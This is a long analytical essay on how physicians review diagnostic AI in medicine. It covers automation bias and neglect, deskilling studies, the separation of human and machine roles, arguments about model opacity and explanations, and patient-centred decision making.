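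Anchoring isn't inevitable, however. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial with real patients in which a chatbot prepared reports for specialists. The investigators could not distinguish these specialists' clinical notes from those of colleagues who had no report, which is good evidence that the specialists were not simply copying the chatbot. The trial does not show whether they caught its mistakes.

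Reviewers can also give a correct output too little weight, which researchers call automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their radiologists combined the two sources, using odds, or the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the output)

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the output should multiply the odds. Each number would be 1 if the radiologists had weighed both sources correctly, so they gave the model about a quarter of the correct weight. If a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% and the output should multiply the odds by four, the correct answer is 50%, but these weights give about 30%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect, in an experiment where the AI gave recommendations in words instead of probabilities.

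Neglect alone would only waste some of the model's information. The radiologists made a more damaging mistake by treating the output as independent of what they had seen, though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 60% because of a conspicuous shadow. If the model's estimate takes the same shadow into account and is only 30%, she should probably lower hers. But if she treats the 30% as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, because 30% is above the average patient's 10%. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the output as independent would have shifted the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction like this, and the radiologists' accuracy fell when they saw it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also concludes, from theory, that extra information never makes an ideal reasoner's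 decisions worse on average but can do so for someone who ignores the overlap.

The same physician can show both automation neglect and automation bias. She may give the model too little weight overall and still accept some of its errors. Telling physicians to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would then fix one problem and worsen the other.

Time pressure probably makes all this worse, since a rushed reviewer can do little except accept or ignore the output. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as an output gets harder to verify. But more time may not be enough. The radiologists in Agarwal's study had no time limit, and payments for accuracy did not significantly change their results.

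### Corrections and new mistakes

A reviewer who catches a model's errors also overturns some of its correct results. In an invented example, a model reads 2,000 chest X-rays, of which 200 show pneumonia. It misses 20 cases and raises 180 false alarms. A physician then reviews every result, correcting 40% of the model's errors and overturning 5% of its correct results.

| | Model alone | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | After review |
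|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 20 | 8 | 9 | 21 |
| False alarms | 180 | 72 | 81 | 189 |
| All errors | 200 | 80 | 90 | 210 |

The physician corrects 80 errors but overturns 90 correct results, so patients are slightly worse off. Because the model is right nine times as often as it is wrong, she reduces total errors only if the share of errors she corrects is more than nine times the share of correct results she overturns. Hers is only eight times as large. If the model were wrong in just 2% of cases, that share would have to be more than 49 times as large. As models improve, a reviewer is therefore less able to reduce errors unless she becomes much more selective about which results she overturns.

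The physician could reduce errors by intervening only when she is very sure. She might then correct 20% of the errors and overturn 1% of the correct results, which would remove 40 errors and add 18, reducing the total from 200 to 178.

The total also gives a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equal weight. If the hospital allowed her to add findings but not to dismiss the model's, she would reduce the misses from 20 to 12 but increase the false alarms from 180 to 261. With the earlier weighting, in which one found case is worth nine unnecessary referrals, the 81 extra false alarms slightly outweigh the eight extra cases found. For a more dangerous disease, the same rule would be well worth adopting.

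The hospital's own records would show that the physician changed 170 of the 2,000 results, and the hospital could easily take that as a sign of diligent review. It would need a reference standard to find out that 90 of the changes were mistakes.

### Loss of skill

Physicians who work with AI every day may become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced detection software. According to Sánchez, they compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, and adjusting for other factors did not remove the difference (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). But the study was not randomized, and a change in the mix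 of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some or all of the fall.

In a Norwegian trial of AI software, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill among endoscopists. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists performed before, during and after their use of the software. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

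| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced group's improvement while the software was running. The group's later detection rate of 36.3% may overstate how much of that improvement lasted, because three of its seven endoscopists, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Adjusting for differences between endoscopists almost eliminates the apparent lasting benefit (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

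The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the software in their other procedures and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill could fade once the software is gone. A hospital that uses AI all the time would still have reason to worry, because its physicians would be in the same position as the Polish endoscopists. They might be least vigilant when the software fails or cannot handle a case.

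It is also unclear how much a lower adenoma detection rate harms patients. In about 17,600 colonoscopies, *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* associates AI with a rise in adenoma detection from 27.3% to 29.5%, mostly from very small growths. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not improve. If the adenomas that the Polish endoscopists missed were also mostly very small, the fall in their detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% would be less harmful than it appears.

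Trainees face a different risk, because someone who always has AI may never acquire the skill. Hanhart and Zohar call this "never-skilling". *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against it, because endoscopists who had trained with detection software later did better colonoscopies on their own. The study was retrospective and covered six people, so the question is still open.

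### Separating the roles

If physicians and models often do worse together than they should, one solution is to stop giving them the same task. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol argued for this in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their three models:

- AI goes first, for example by preparing the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
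- The radiologist goes first, and AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- The hospital allocates cases. AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest get both.

Only the allocation model necessarily includes a machine-only role. In their example, AI clears normal images and passes the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

Agarwal, Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated how cases might be divided between radiologists and a model when checking for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the model should decide almost everything. If it costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the model's output. Compared with radiologists reading everything unaided, the most accurate allocation reduced costly errors and saved about $4.90 of radiologist time per patient. If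 radiologists could learn to combine the model's output with their own judgment correctly, many more cases would go to both, so the argument for keeping the two separate depends partly on errors that training might one day correct.

Separating the model's cases from the physician's also carries risks that a calculation from past cases can understate. When a model handles a case alone, nobody can catch its errors, so the hospital needs good evidence on exactly those cases. The physician's work changes as well. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that if software removes the likely normal mammograms, cancer becomes more common among the rest, and radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag an image. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes before hospitals adopt their models widely.

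Defenders of physician review reply that physicians know things the model doesn't, and the evidence supports them. In Agarwal's experiment, access to the clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' opinion, and the radiologists' judgements contained information that the model's output lacked. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) offers a way to check for such information elsewhere, by comparing patients whom an algorithm cannot distinguish using their recorded data. If physicians' predictions still track which of these patients turn out to be ill, the physicians must be using something that is not in the data. Physicians passed this test in a case where a screening tool was arguably more accurate than they were, so a hospital that replaced them because of the tool's better score would have lost useful information.

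But this reply does not show that physicians should review every output. If their advantage comes from the clinical history, a hospital could try to give the model that history, although privacy rules and practical obstacles often make this hard. It could also send physicians the cases where the history matters most. A radiologist who reads scans remotely without the history doesn't have this advantage.

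Physicians may also notice that the question put to the model does not fit the case, as when a clinic tests a patient with blurred vision only for retinopathy. The model's confidence score won't reveal this mismatch because, as Hanhart and Zohar point out, the score can be high even for a patient unlike those in the validation data. Clinic staff can use a checklist to screen out foreseeable mismatches, for example by sending everyone with symptoms to a doctor, but a checklist can't cover mismatches nobody has thought of. Noticing these is a better reason to keep a physician than the hope that she will spot a faint tumour the model missed. However, she would have to see the patient, and the experiments above did not measure how often physicians notice such mismatches.

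### What effective review requires

A physician reviewing a system's output needs something to check it against. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study by Lebovitz and colleagues (2022), who observed radiologists using AI in three departments of a hospital. Those reading chest CT scans could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans, and they questioned the AI's results seriously. Radiologists in the other two departments, including one where they had only a single X-ray of a hand, tended to accept or dismiss the results without much thought. Before buying a system, a hospital should therefore ask how a physician could check a doubtful result, for example with a second test, an earlier image or a conversation with the patient.

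Reading time is easier to plan for. The radiologists in Agarwal's study took 2.8 minutes per patient on average and were slightly slower with the AI, so one radiologist would need more than nine hours to read 200 X-rays.

The reviewer must also be able to overrule the model in practice. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), clinicians discussed AI that would check the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Several worried that junior colleagues would not be confident enough to contradict it. A legal duty of human oversight can require a physician's signature without making a junior doctor on a night shift confident enough to disagree. She needs a senior colleague she can call, and she should not be penalized for a reasonable objection that turns out to be wrong.

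Recording an opinion before seeing the model's output protects the reviewer's independent judgement. It also lets the hospital see when the output changed her mind and whether the change was an improvement. Hanhart and Zohar recommend this for trainees, with a supervisor to settle disagreements. They cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians worked on written cases with a language model. Overall accuracy was much the same whether the model gave its assessment before or after theirs. The trial was exploratory, but it suggests that asking the physician first has little downside except the added time, which makes the rule unsuitable for emergencies in which minutes matter.

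None of these conditions guarantees that a reviewer catches errors, so the hospital has to measure how often she does. One method is to mix archived cases with known outcomes into her ordinary work, some with a wrong output and some with a correct one. She should not know which cases are tests, and no current patient's care should depend on them. The correct outputs matter as much as the wrong ones because they show how often she overturns a good result. A reliable estimate requires many test cases. If she catches 20 of 50 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate is about 28% to 54%.

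Studies also need to define a caught error carefully. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts automation bias whenever a resident's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some residents might have made the same mistake without the AI. Only an opinion recorded before the resident sees the suggestion, or a comparison group without AI, can distinguish those mistakes from the ones the AI caused.

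If nobody measures a model's performance, poor results can go unnoticed for a long time, even when clinicians see every alert. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when researchers independently checked the model across 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians couldn't recognize this pattern because they saw the alerts one at a time.

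A hospital that cannot meet these conditions still has to decide what to do with the model. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 61 intensive care clinicians about sharing work with AI. They conclude that clinicians should answer for results only if they can interpret, predict and control the system. If they cannot, and the system is less reliable than people, hospitals should either not rely on it or hold someone other than the clinician accountable. If it is at least as reliable as people, hospitals should consider letting it work alone. These recommendations rest on opinions, not patient outcomes, but they avoid blaming a physician for errors she has no realistic chance of catching, which is the hardest arrangement to defend.

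## Deciding whether opacity justifies keeping a physician

Some people would keep physicians in charge of diagnosis because nobody can follow how an opaque model gets from its input to its output. Their objection would apply even to a model that was right more often than any physician, so better accuracy figures don't automatically answer it. In steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody should act on a diagnosis without a justification for it.
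2. A justification has to consist of reasons that someone can inspect.
3. An opaque model gives no such reasons for its output.
4. A physician who reviews the case can supply them.
5. An opaque model's output should therefore take effect only after a physician has reviewed the case.

The first step is hard to dispute, since a wrong diagnosis can lead to harmful treatment or no treatment. Critics have mostly attacked the second step. The third is true of most deep learning models, although some developers hope to change that by adding explanations. The fourth gets less attention than the second but is the weakest, because a physician who cannot see a model's reasons may have none of her own to rely on instead.

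### Accuracy without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London rejected the second step in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree with him but set out his case fairly in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022). Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium has stabilized patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their physician knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because some patients will suffer if a hospital turns down a more accurate model for one that is easier to understand.

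Medical history gives him some support. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. They could explain why they operated this way, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

Critics reply that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows his diagnosis, and she can look up whether the trials included people of his age and how many of them improved. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, also distinguish why a treatment works from why a doctor recommends it. But they concede that the distinction partly favours London, because the doctor's recommendation usually rests on trials.

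The critics' reply works well against a model that suggests a drug nobody has tried for the patient's disease, but less well against a screening test. A clinic that uses IDx-DR can look up whom the 2018 trial included and how often the software was right, which is much the same kind of knowledge the doctor has about lithium.

The comparison with drugs sets a standard that much medical software has not met. A drug trial usually measures whether patients get better, while an accuracy study measures whether a model agrees with a reference standard. Babic, Gerke and colleagues reported in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that most machine-learning devices had entered the American market after their makers showed they were equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. Anyone who defends opaque software by pointing to aspirin should therefore want companies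 to test that software as thoroughly as a drug.

### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why testing can replace inspection. Under computational reliabilism, a physician is justified in believing a program's result if it came from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't have to follow the process herself. They list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable:

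- Its developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Its results reflect real features of the problem and don't depend on some arbitrary choice in the model's design.
- It has a record of earlier uses, including the failures.
- Experts in the field have judged it sound.

A hospital can use this list to decide what evidence to collect, but not how much. The formal definition only requires a reliable system to be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that got lucky. That bar is far too low for detecting heart attacks, so the hospital still has to decide which error rates it can accept. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They present their theory as not requiring it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Only the first position fits the rest of their argument.

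They then argue that a reliable result isn't enough reason to act. Their example is a model that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. Suppose it reliably estimates a 30% risk for a group of 100 babies. If doctors give all of them antibiotics immediately, about 70 risk side effects from treatment for an infection they would never have had. If doctors wait for symptoms, about 30 start treatment late. Both policies put safety first in some sense, and the 30% figure doesn't settle which is better. So a physician can be fully justified in believing the model and still have to decide what to do.

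Durán and Jongsma conclude that humans must stay involved in such decisions. This does not require a physician to review every case, because people can sometimes choose the action in advance for a whole group. In retinal screening, for example, people have already decided that everyone with a positive result should see a specialist. The sepsis example also has little to do with opacity, since doctors would face the same choice even if they understood every calculation in the model.

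### What inspection can catch

Yoon and colleagues want developers to give interpretability as much weight as testing, partly because a model can score well for bad reasons. They cite a program that appeared to distinguish huskies from wolves perfectly but relied only on snow in the background, a flaw that could not be detected from its accuracy score.

Medical models have made similar mistakes. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite studies of programs that looked for COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Some relied on irrelevant marks in the images and failed when researchers tried them at new hospitals. Testing can therefore expose a shortcut, but only with cases where the shortcut stops working. More photographs of wolves in snow would not have revealed the problem. Knowing what a model relies on helps testers choose the right cases.

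Inspection also helps when a model accurately predicts something other than what a hospital needs to know. A well-known neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. Past patients with asthma had in fact died less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home could have killed patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma. A precise description of the network's role might also have prevented the mistake, since nobody had tested it as a way of deciding who needed a hospital bed.

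None of these discoveries came from a physician reviewing one patient's result. Someone who sees a single correctly labelled wolf has no reason to suspect that the model relied on the snow. Developers, regulators and independent researchers are best placed to find such faults because they can examine thousands of cases, sometimes without inspecting the model's internal workings. Yoon and colleagues describe how researchers used large, detailed datasets to show that an American health insurance algorithm was biased against Black patients. The researchers did this without access to the algorithm's reasoning, although access would have made their work easier.

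Yoon and colleagues also connect interpretability with blame. They imagine a model that mistakes COVID-19 for a common cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. A physician who could see that the model's reasoning was faulty bears more of the blame than one who could not. If so, more of the blame for an opaque model's mistake falls on its developers and testers, but a physician who cannot see the fault does not protect the patient from it.

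### When the physician and the model disagree

Some philosophers worry about the position of a physician who has to work with an opaque model. Suppose a dermatologist is 80% sure a patient has one skin disease, and the model gives a similar figure for another. She could ask a colleague to explain a conflicting diagnosis, but she cannot find out how the model reached its answer. The two percentages may not be comparable, because neural networks often assign too high a probability to their predictions and people have no fixed scale for stating their confidence. She can keep her own diagnosis or accept the model's, but she has little basis for combining them. She may defer to the model to protect herself if she thinks a mistake will be easier to defend when the model made it too.

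A hospital can partly solve this problem by checking how often the model was right in past disagreements, which requires establishing the true diagnosis in each case. If the model was right in 70 out of 100 disagreements over these two diseases, the dermatologist has a good reason to lean towards its answer, even without an explanation. With only 100 cases, the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval about 60% to 78%).

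The disagreement problem also undermines the fourth step of the argument for physician review. If the dermatologist cannot weigh the model's output against her own opinion, her review may not supply the justification the output lacked. She helps only if she has good evidence of her own, such as the feel of the lesion or a biopsy result.

Some ethicists would therefore let physicians rely on opaque models in only two situations. In one, the physician can independently confirm the output once she has seen it, as a writer can recognize a spelling mistake when a spellchecker underlines it. In the other, the patient's condition is so dire that there is little to lose.

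The confirmation rule suits a model that points to something a physician can see. It saves no time on negative results, because she has to read the whole scan to confirm that it is normal. It also discards correct findings that she can't recognize. If the model correctly marks 100 tumours and she can recognize only 85 of them, the other 15 patients lose the benefit of its better detection. A biopsy could confirm those 15 tumours without anyone understanding how the model found them. The rule would be better if it accepted any independent check, including a second test such as the sputum test that follows a suspicious X-ray in tuberculosis screening.

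Desperate circumstances are a less convincing exception for diagnosis. Patients whom physicians have repeatedly failed to diagnose often have rare diseases or unusual combinations of common ones. Training data include few such cases, so models are likely to be least reliable for these patients. A model's suggestion could still be useful if doctors can test it safely before starting treatment.

### When a less accurate model might do more good

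Hatherley and colleagues argue that an interpretable model could lead to better outcomes than a more accurate opaque one. Clinicians sometimes reject a program's advice even though it has performed well, which researchers call algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts and people who have seen the program make a mistake, and when the program seems opaque.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a disease. An opaque model detects it in 920 of them, but physicians act on only 80% of its alerts, so 736 patients get treatment. An interpretable model detects it in 880, and physicians act on 95% of its alerts, so 836 get treatment. The less accurate model helps 100 more people, assuming that patients go untreated when physicians ignore an alert.

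Hatherley and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not cite a trial in which it happened. Physicians who accept more of a model's alerts may also accept more of its false ones. More importantly, the argument assumes that a physician decides whether to act on each alert. If all 920 alerts led directly to referral and the patients attended, the opaque model would do better. So the argument gives hospitals that have already decided to keep a physician a reason to choose an interpretable model, but it does not show that they should keep one.

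Choosing an interpretable model may not require giving up much accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues discuss, argues that interpretable models can perform about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as ages and laboratory values. She thinks people should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision only if no interpretable model can match it. Babic and colleagues agree about simple data but expect a loss of accuracy with images and genetic sequences, though Rudin and a co-author point to several image studies in which the loss was small. A hospital that wants to buy an opaque model based on a few blood tests should at least ask how it compares with a simple scoring formula, because the hospital gains nothing from the opacity if the formula does equally well.

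Babic and colleagues would also accept lower accuracy when a model helps divide scarce resources. If it estimates kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, the people who don't get one have a claim to know the rules. This argument is about fairness, so it would hold even if the opaque model made no medical errors.

### Why added explanations may not help

Many developers keep the opaque model and add a second program to explain its outputs. Babic and colleagues distinguish this approach from using an interpretable model, whose own calculation people can follow. The second program uses the opaque model's outputs to find a simpler rule that gives similar answers, often only for cases close to the patient's. Because this rule only approximates the model, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the result. Babic and colleagues say such reasons give users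 "ersatz understanding".

Such explanations can also be unstable. Changing a few pixels in an image may hardly affect the diagnosis but produce a very different explanation, and even experts may not be able to say why. Durán and Jongsma add that the explaining program may itself be opaque, in which case users have to trust two programs instead of one.

Even a faithful explanation may fail to justify the result. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a program that highlights the part of a breast scan that most influenced a high-risk rating. If a physician has already looked there and found nothing suspicious, the highlight shows her where her reading differs from the model's, but gives her no reason to think the rating is correct.

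The 2023 experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate also tested explanations. Hanhart and Zohar report that some clinicians saw pictures showing that the model was focusing on medically irrelevant parts of the image. The pictures restored none of the lost accuracy, and two thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be biased in this way. In another study they cite, adding explanations to correct advice made physicians outside their own specialty more accurate but did little for specialists. Explanations can therefore help people use good advice without helping them recognize bad advice, as a safety check must.

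Added explanations are more useful to developers than to physicians. One such explanation revealed that an image classifier was recognizing wolves by the snow behind them. A developer can compare hundreds of imperfect explanations, form a suspicion and test it on new images, whereas a physician must interpret a single explanation while a patient waits. Regulators could reasonably encourage developers to use these tools without treating them as a substitute for evidence that the model works.

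### Whether physicians are opaque too

Physicians often cannot say how they reached a diagnosis. A radiologist may recognize a tumour at a glance and only then think of reasons, and psychologists have found that people are often wrong about the causes of their own decisions. It is therefore fair to ask why opacity should rule out a model but not a radiologist.

Hanhart and Zohar accept that human expertise is opaque, but argue that a colleague differs from a model because other people can question her and hold her to account. Her answers are useful even if they are rationalizations that do not describe how she reached her opinion. If she says that a nodule looks malignant because its edge is irregular, another radiologist can check that justification by examining the edge, whether or not it was what first made her suspicious.

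By the same standard, a chatbot that gives reasons can still be useful even though they may not describe how it produced its answer. A physician can check a claim about the edge of a nodule wherever it came from, but a program that returns only "refer" or "negative" gives her no such claim. On opacity, models should be judged by whether their output gives her something to check, and some do better than others.

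Accountability is harder to transfer. A radiologist belongs to a profession that can retrain or expel her, so she has reasons to be careful that a program lacks. Hanhart and Zohar propose that clinicians place their trust in the people and organizations behind a model, including its developer, the regulator and the hospital, because these can break commitments and answer for it. That seems right, and it suggests that a physician does not always have to review each result, provided someone accepts responsibility before the model is used.

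Hanhart and Zohar also argue that a radiologist's mistakes are largely idiosyncratic, while a model's mistakes affect whole groups of patients at every hospital that uses it. This exaggerates the difference, because physicians share some mistakes too, such as missing heart attacks more often in women than in men. A model's consistent errors can also be easier to find and correct, since a single update can fix them everywhere, but somebody has to look for them. Hanhart and Zohar point out that physicians who overrule a diagnostic model correct only that one result unless the hospital has a way to collect their objections and pass them on.

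### Judging an individual from a group

Two papers from 2026 raise a related objection, that models learn from populations but physicians have to diagnose individuals. Toma and Yusupov describe a program that detects 95% of pneumonias and correctly clears 90% of people without pneumonia. A physician with a positive result still doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia or is a false alarm. Toma and Yusupov say that no larger dataset or better algorithm can remove this uncertainty. Hanhart and Zohar go further, claiming that a model's published performance and official approval do not by themselves justify relying on its output for an individual patient.

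The program does tell the physician something about her patient, though it leaves her uncertain. If 10% of the people tested have pneumonia, a positive result raises her patient's risk from 10% to about 51%. Toma and Yusupov concede that models can estimate an individual's risk and object only that such estimates are never certain. But physicians never reach certainty either, as Kassirer's view of diagnosis as a hypothesis implies. They too judge a patient by what happened to similar people, in clinical trials or in their own practice. Hanhart and Zohar's stronger claim would also count against ordinary blood tests, which physicians rely on for individual patients every day.

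The rest of the objection concerns information that the model never receives. Suppose a model that sees only chest X-rays gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% chance of having a certain lung infection, and 200 of them have it. The model's estimate is right on average. But 100 of the patients have just returned from a region where the infection is common, and 60 of those are infected, compared with 140 of the other 900. The true risk is therefore 60% for the travellers and about 16% for everyone else. A physician can tell the two groups apart by asking about travel, which the model has no information about.

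Toma and Yusupov list many other clues that physicians pick up before a patient speaks, including a guarded way of walking, a trembling voice and fruity breath, which can signal a dangerous complication of diabetes. They treat the absence of such clues from automated diagnosis as a permanent limit, but clinics can record some of the missing information, such as recent travel. The other clues are a good reason for a physician to meet a patient who has symptoms, but a much weaker reason for a physician to review screening results from people who feel well.

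Opacity makes this missing information harder to use. If a physician knows about a patient's earlier lung surgery but cannot tell whether the model's prediction already reflects signs of it on the X-ray, she may count the surgery twice or not at all. An interpretable model could show her what its prediction was based on.

Models can also go wrong when the input is unfamiliar. Toma and Yusupov describe programs for finding wrist fractures that wrongly flagged many healthy children, whose bones have growth plates that adults lack. In a colonoscopy study they cite, software gave fewer false alarms than endoscopists when the bowel was fully inflated (specificity 95.7% versus 86.7%). It appeared to give more when the bowel was deflated (77.6% versus 84.1%), though the difference could be due to chance. Toma and Yusupov recommend alerts for patients who differ from those in the training data. Such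 alerts could flag an image of a child's wrist in a system built for adults, but they cannot warn about a fact that nobody entered.

### Where opacity should count

Opacity is a serious objection to a machine-only role when no independent check can catch an error, when nobody learns what happened to the patients, or when the model is likely to be used on unfamiliar cases. It matters most when these problems occur together, because each makes the others harder to detect. The table applies these tests to five roles.

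| Machine-only role | Independent check | Feedback on outcomes | Familiar inputs | Weight of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring people from retinal screening | A specialist examines those referred; others should have a yearly retest | Later eye examinations | Usually, if the clinic follows the conditions of use | Low |
| Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis | A laboratory test for positives, nothing for negatives | Good for positives, poor for negatives | Varies between populations | Moderate |
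| Clearing mammograms that nobody reads | None at the time | Interval cancers, if someone counts them | Usually | High until the count is in |
| Discharging patients with harmless-looking moles | None, unless the patient returns | Poor, because doctors rarely remove these moles | Varies with the mole and the photograph | High |
| Naming the cause of chest pain | Only if further tests follow | Incomplete, because patients may go elsewhere | Often not, because symptoms vary widely | High |

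Keeping a physician is the right remedy only if she can supply what is missing. She can provide an independent check if she has evidence the model did not use, and she may recognize an unfamiliar case if she meets the patient. But she cannot make up for missing data on patient outcomes by looking at the same image again, so the hospital has to collect that data by following patients over time. Keeping a physician in the meantime is a precaution, and the hospital should also test whether it helps.

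A domain limit based on opacity should therefore lapse for a role once the model has proved reliable in that role, a suitable check exists and the hospital can find out about the model's errors. Keeping the limit after that would require a different reason, such as the view that patients are owed an explanation from someone who understands their diagnosis.

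## Establishing what patients are owed

If a diagnostic model were never wrong, the only reason to reserve some diagnoses for physicians would be a duty to patients that accuracy cannot satisfy. Only such a duty could therefore support a categorical limit on machine diagnosis, one that applies however accurate the model is.

The duty would also have to be one that only a physician can meet. If a nurse, a leaflet or an appeals office could provide what a hospital owes its patients, no physician would have to examine each case before the result takes effect.

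Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, argues that machine learning is likely to damage trust, empathy and communication between clinicians and patients, and that better accuracy alone would not prevent this. Topol expects the opposite, because software could free doctors to spend more time with each patient. But if hospitals use the time saved to book more appointments, patients will not get the longer conversations Topol hopes for.

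### Deciding together

In patient-centred care, the physician explains what she knows, the patient explains what matters to him, and they decide together. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque models conflict with this ideal:

1. Once a model is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than physicians, a physician should normally adopt its conclusion, just as a family doctor adopts a specialist's reading of a scan.
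2. Patient-centred care requires her to give the patient information he can understand and use.
3. She cannot explain why an opaque model reached its conclusion.
4. She therefore cannot follow the model and also give the patient what patient-centred care requires.

In an example from Bjerring and Busch, a model predicts that a woman called Mary has a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. She asks why her risk is so high, and her doctor can only say that the model is very reliable. In a second version, the model ranks removal of both breasts far above the treatment Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but not why the model ranks her preferred one so low. Mary can still reject the top-ranked treatment, but Bjerring and Busch doubt that she can make an informed decision. Gerdes (2025) describes the danger as a double paternalism, in which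 the physician follows the model without understanding it and the patient then follows the physician.

Even if the model were never wrong and Mary had no need to check it, she could still use its reasons. Her preferred treatment might fail only because of another medicine she takes, which she could stop, and a ranking of fixed options would not tell her that. *Consequences of unexplainable machine learning for the notions of a trusted doctor* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2019) points out that doctors sometimes check a patient's understanding by asking why she thinks they recommended a treatment. If Mary can answer only that a computer ranked it first, she doesn't understand much about why it was recommended.

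The argument is much weaker for a screening referral. A patient with a positive retinal result has to decide whether to see an eye specialist. She needs to know how often such referrals prove unnecessary and what she risks by not going, and a nurse or a leaflet can tell her. If she asks why the software flagged her, the specialist can examine her retina and explain what is there. A patient with a negative result could still arrange an eye examination, so the clinic should tell her how often negative results are wrong.

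Bjerring and Busch discuss only software that assists physicians. They expect opacity to cause more problems as human involvement decreases, though they acknowledge that this may depend on the application. Retinal screening suggests that the decision the patient faces can matter more than how many people helped reach the result.

A cancer diagnosis may require a choice between treatments, some of them irreversible, and the best choice depends on what the patient values. However accurate the diagnosis is, someone has to talk to the patient to find out what she is afraid of and notice if she has misunderstood an option, which a leaflet cannot do. But that person need not have made or checked the diagnosis. Cancer specialists already discuss treatment based on a pathologist's report on tissue they have never examined. Bjerring and Busch's argument therefore supports a limit on starting treatment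 without a conversation, but gives much less support to a rule that only physicians may find the cancer.

### Where values enter a diagnosis

A clinic's cut-off reflects a view about which error is worse, and patients may disagree with it. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives two women an 8% chance of cancer, and the clinic offers a biopsy at 10%. One woman would accept 19 unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so her threshold is 5% and she would want the biopsy. The other would accept only four, so her threshold is 20% and she would decline it. Under the clinic's rule, only the second woman gets the decision she would want, although the model's estimate is equally good for both.

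Training data also reflect human choices. De Boer and Kudina describe Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments that was trained on data from a single New York hospital whose patients were generally affluent. Oncologists in Taiwan found that its advice favoured American prescribing habits, whereas they often gave their own patients lower doses to reduce side effects. Choices made in labelling data, such as the grade at which retinopathy counts as more than mild, affect diagnostic models in the same way.

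Developers also choose a system's goal. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, notes that Watson favoured treatments likely to prolong life over those that would protect its quality. Another system recommends insulin doses that control blood sugar but can let it fall dangerously low. He replies that textbooks contain values too, that doctors also differ in their thresholds, and that a clinician who knows a system's values can allow for them when talking to the patient.

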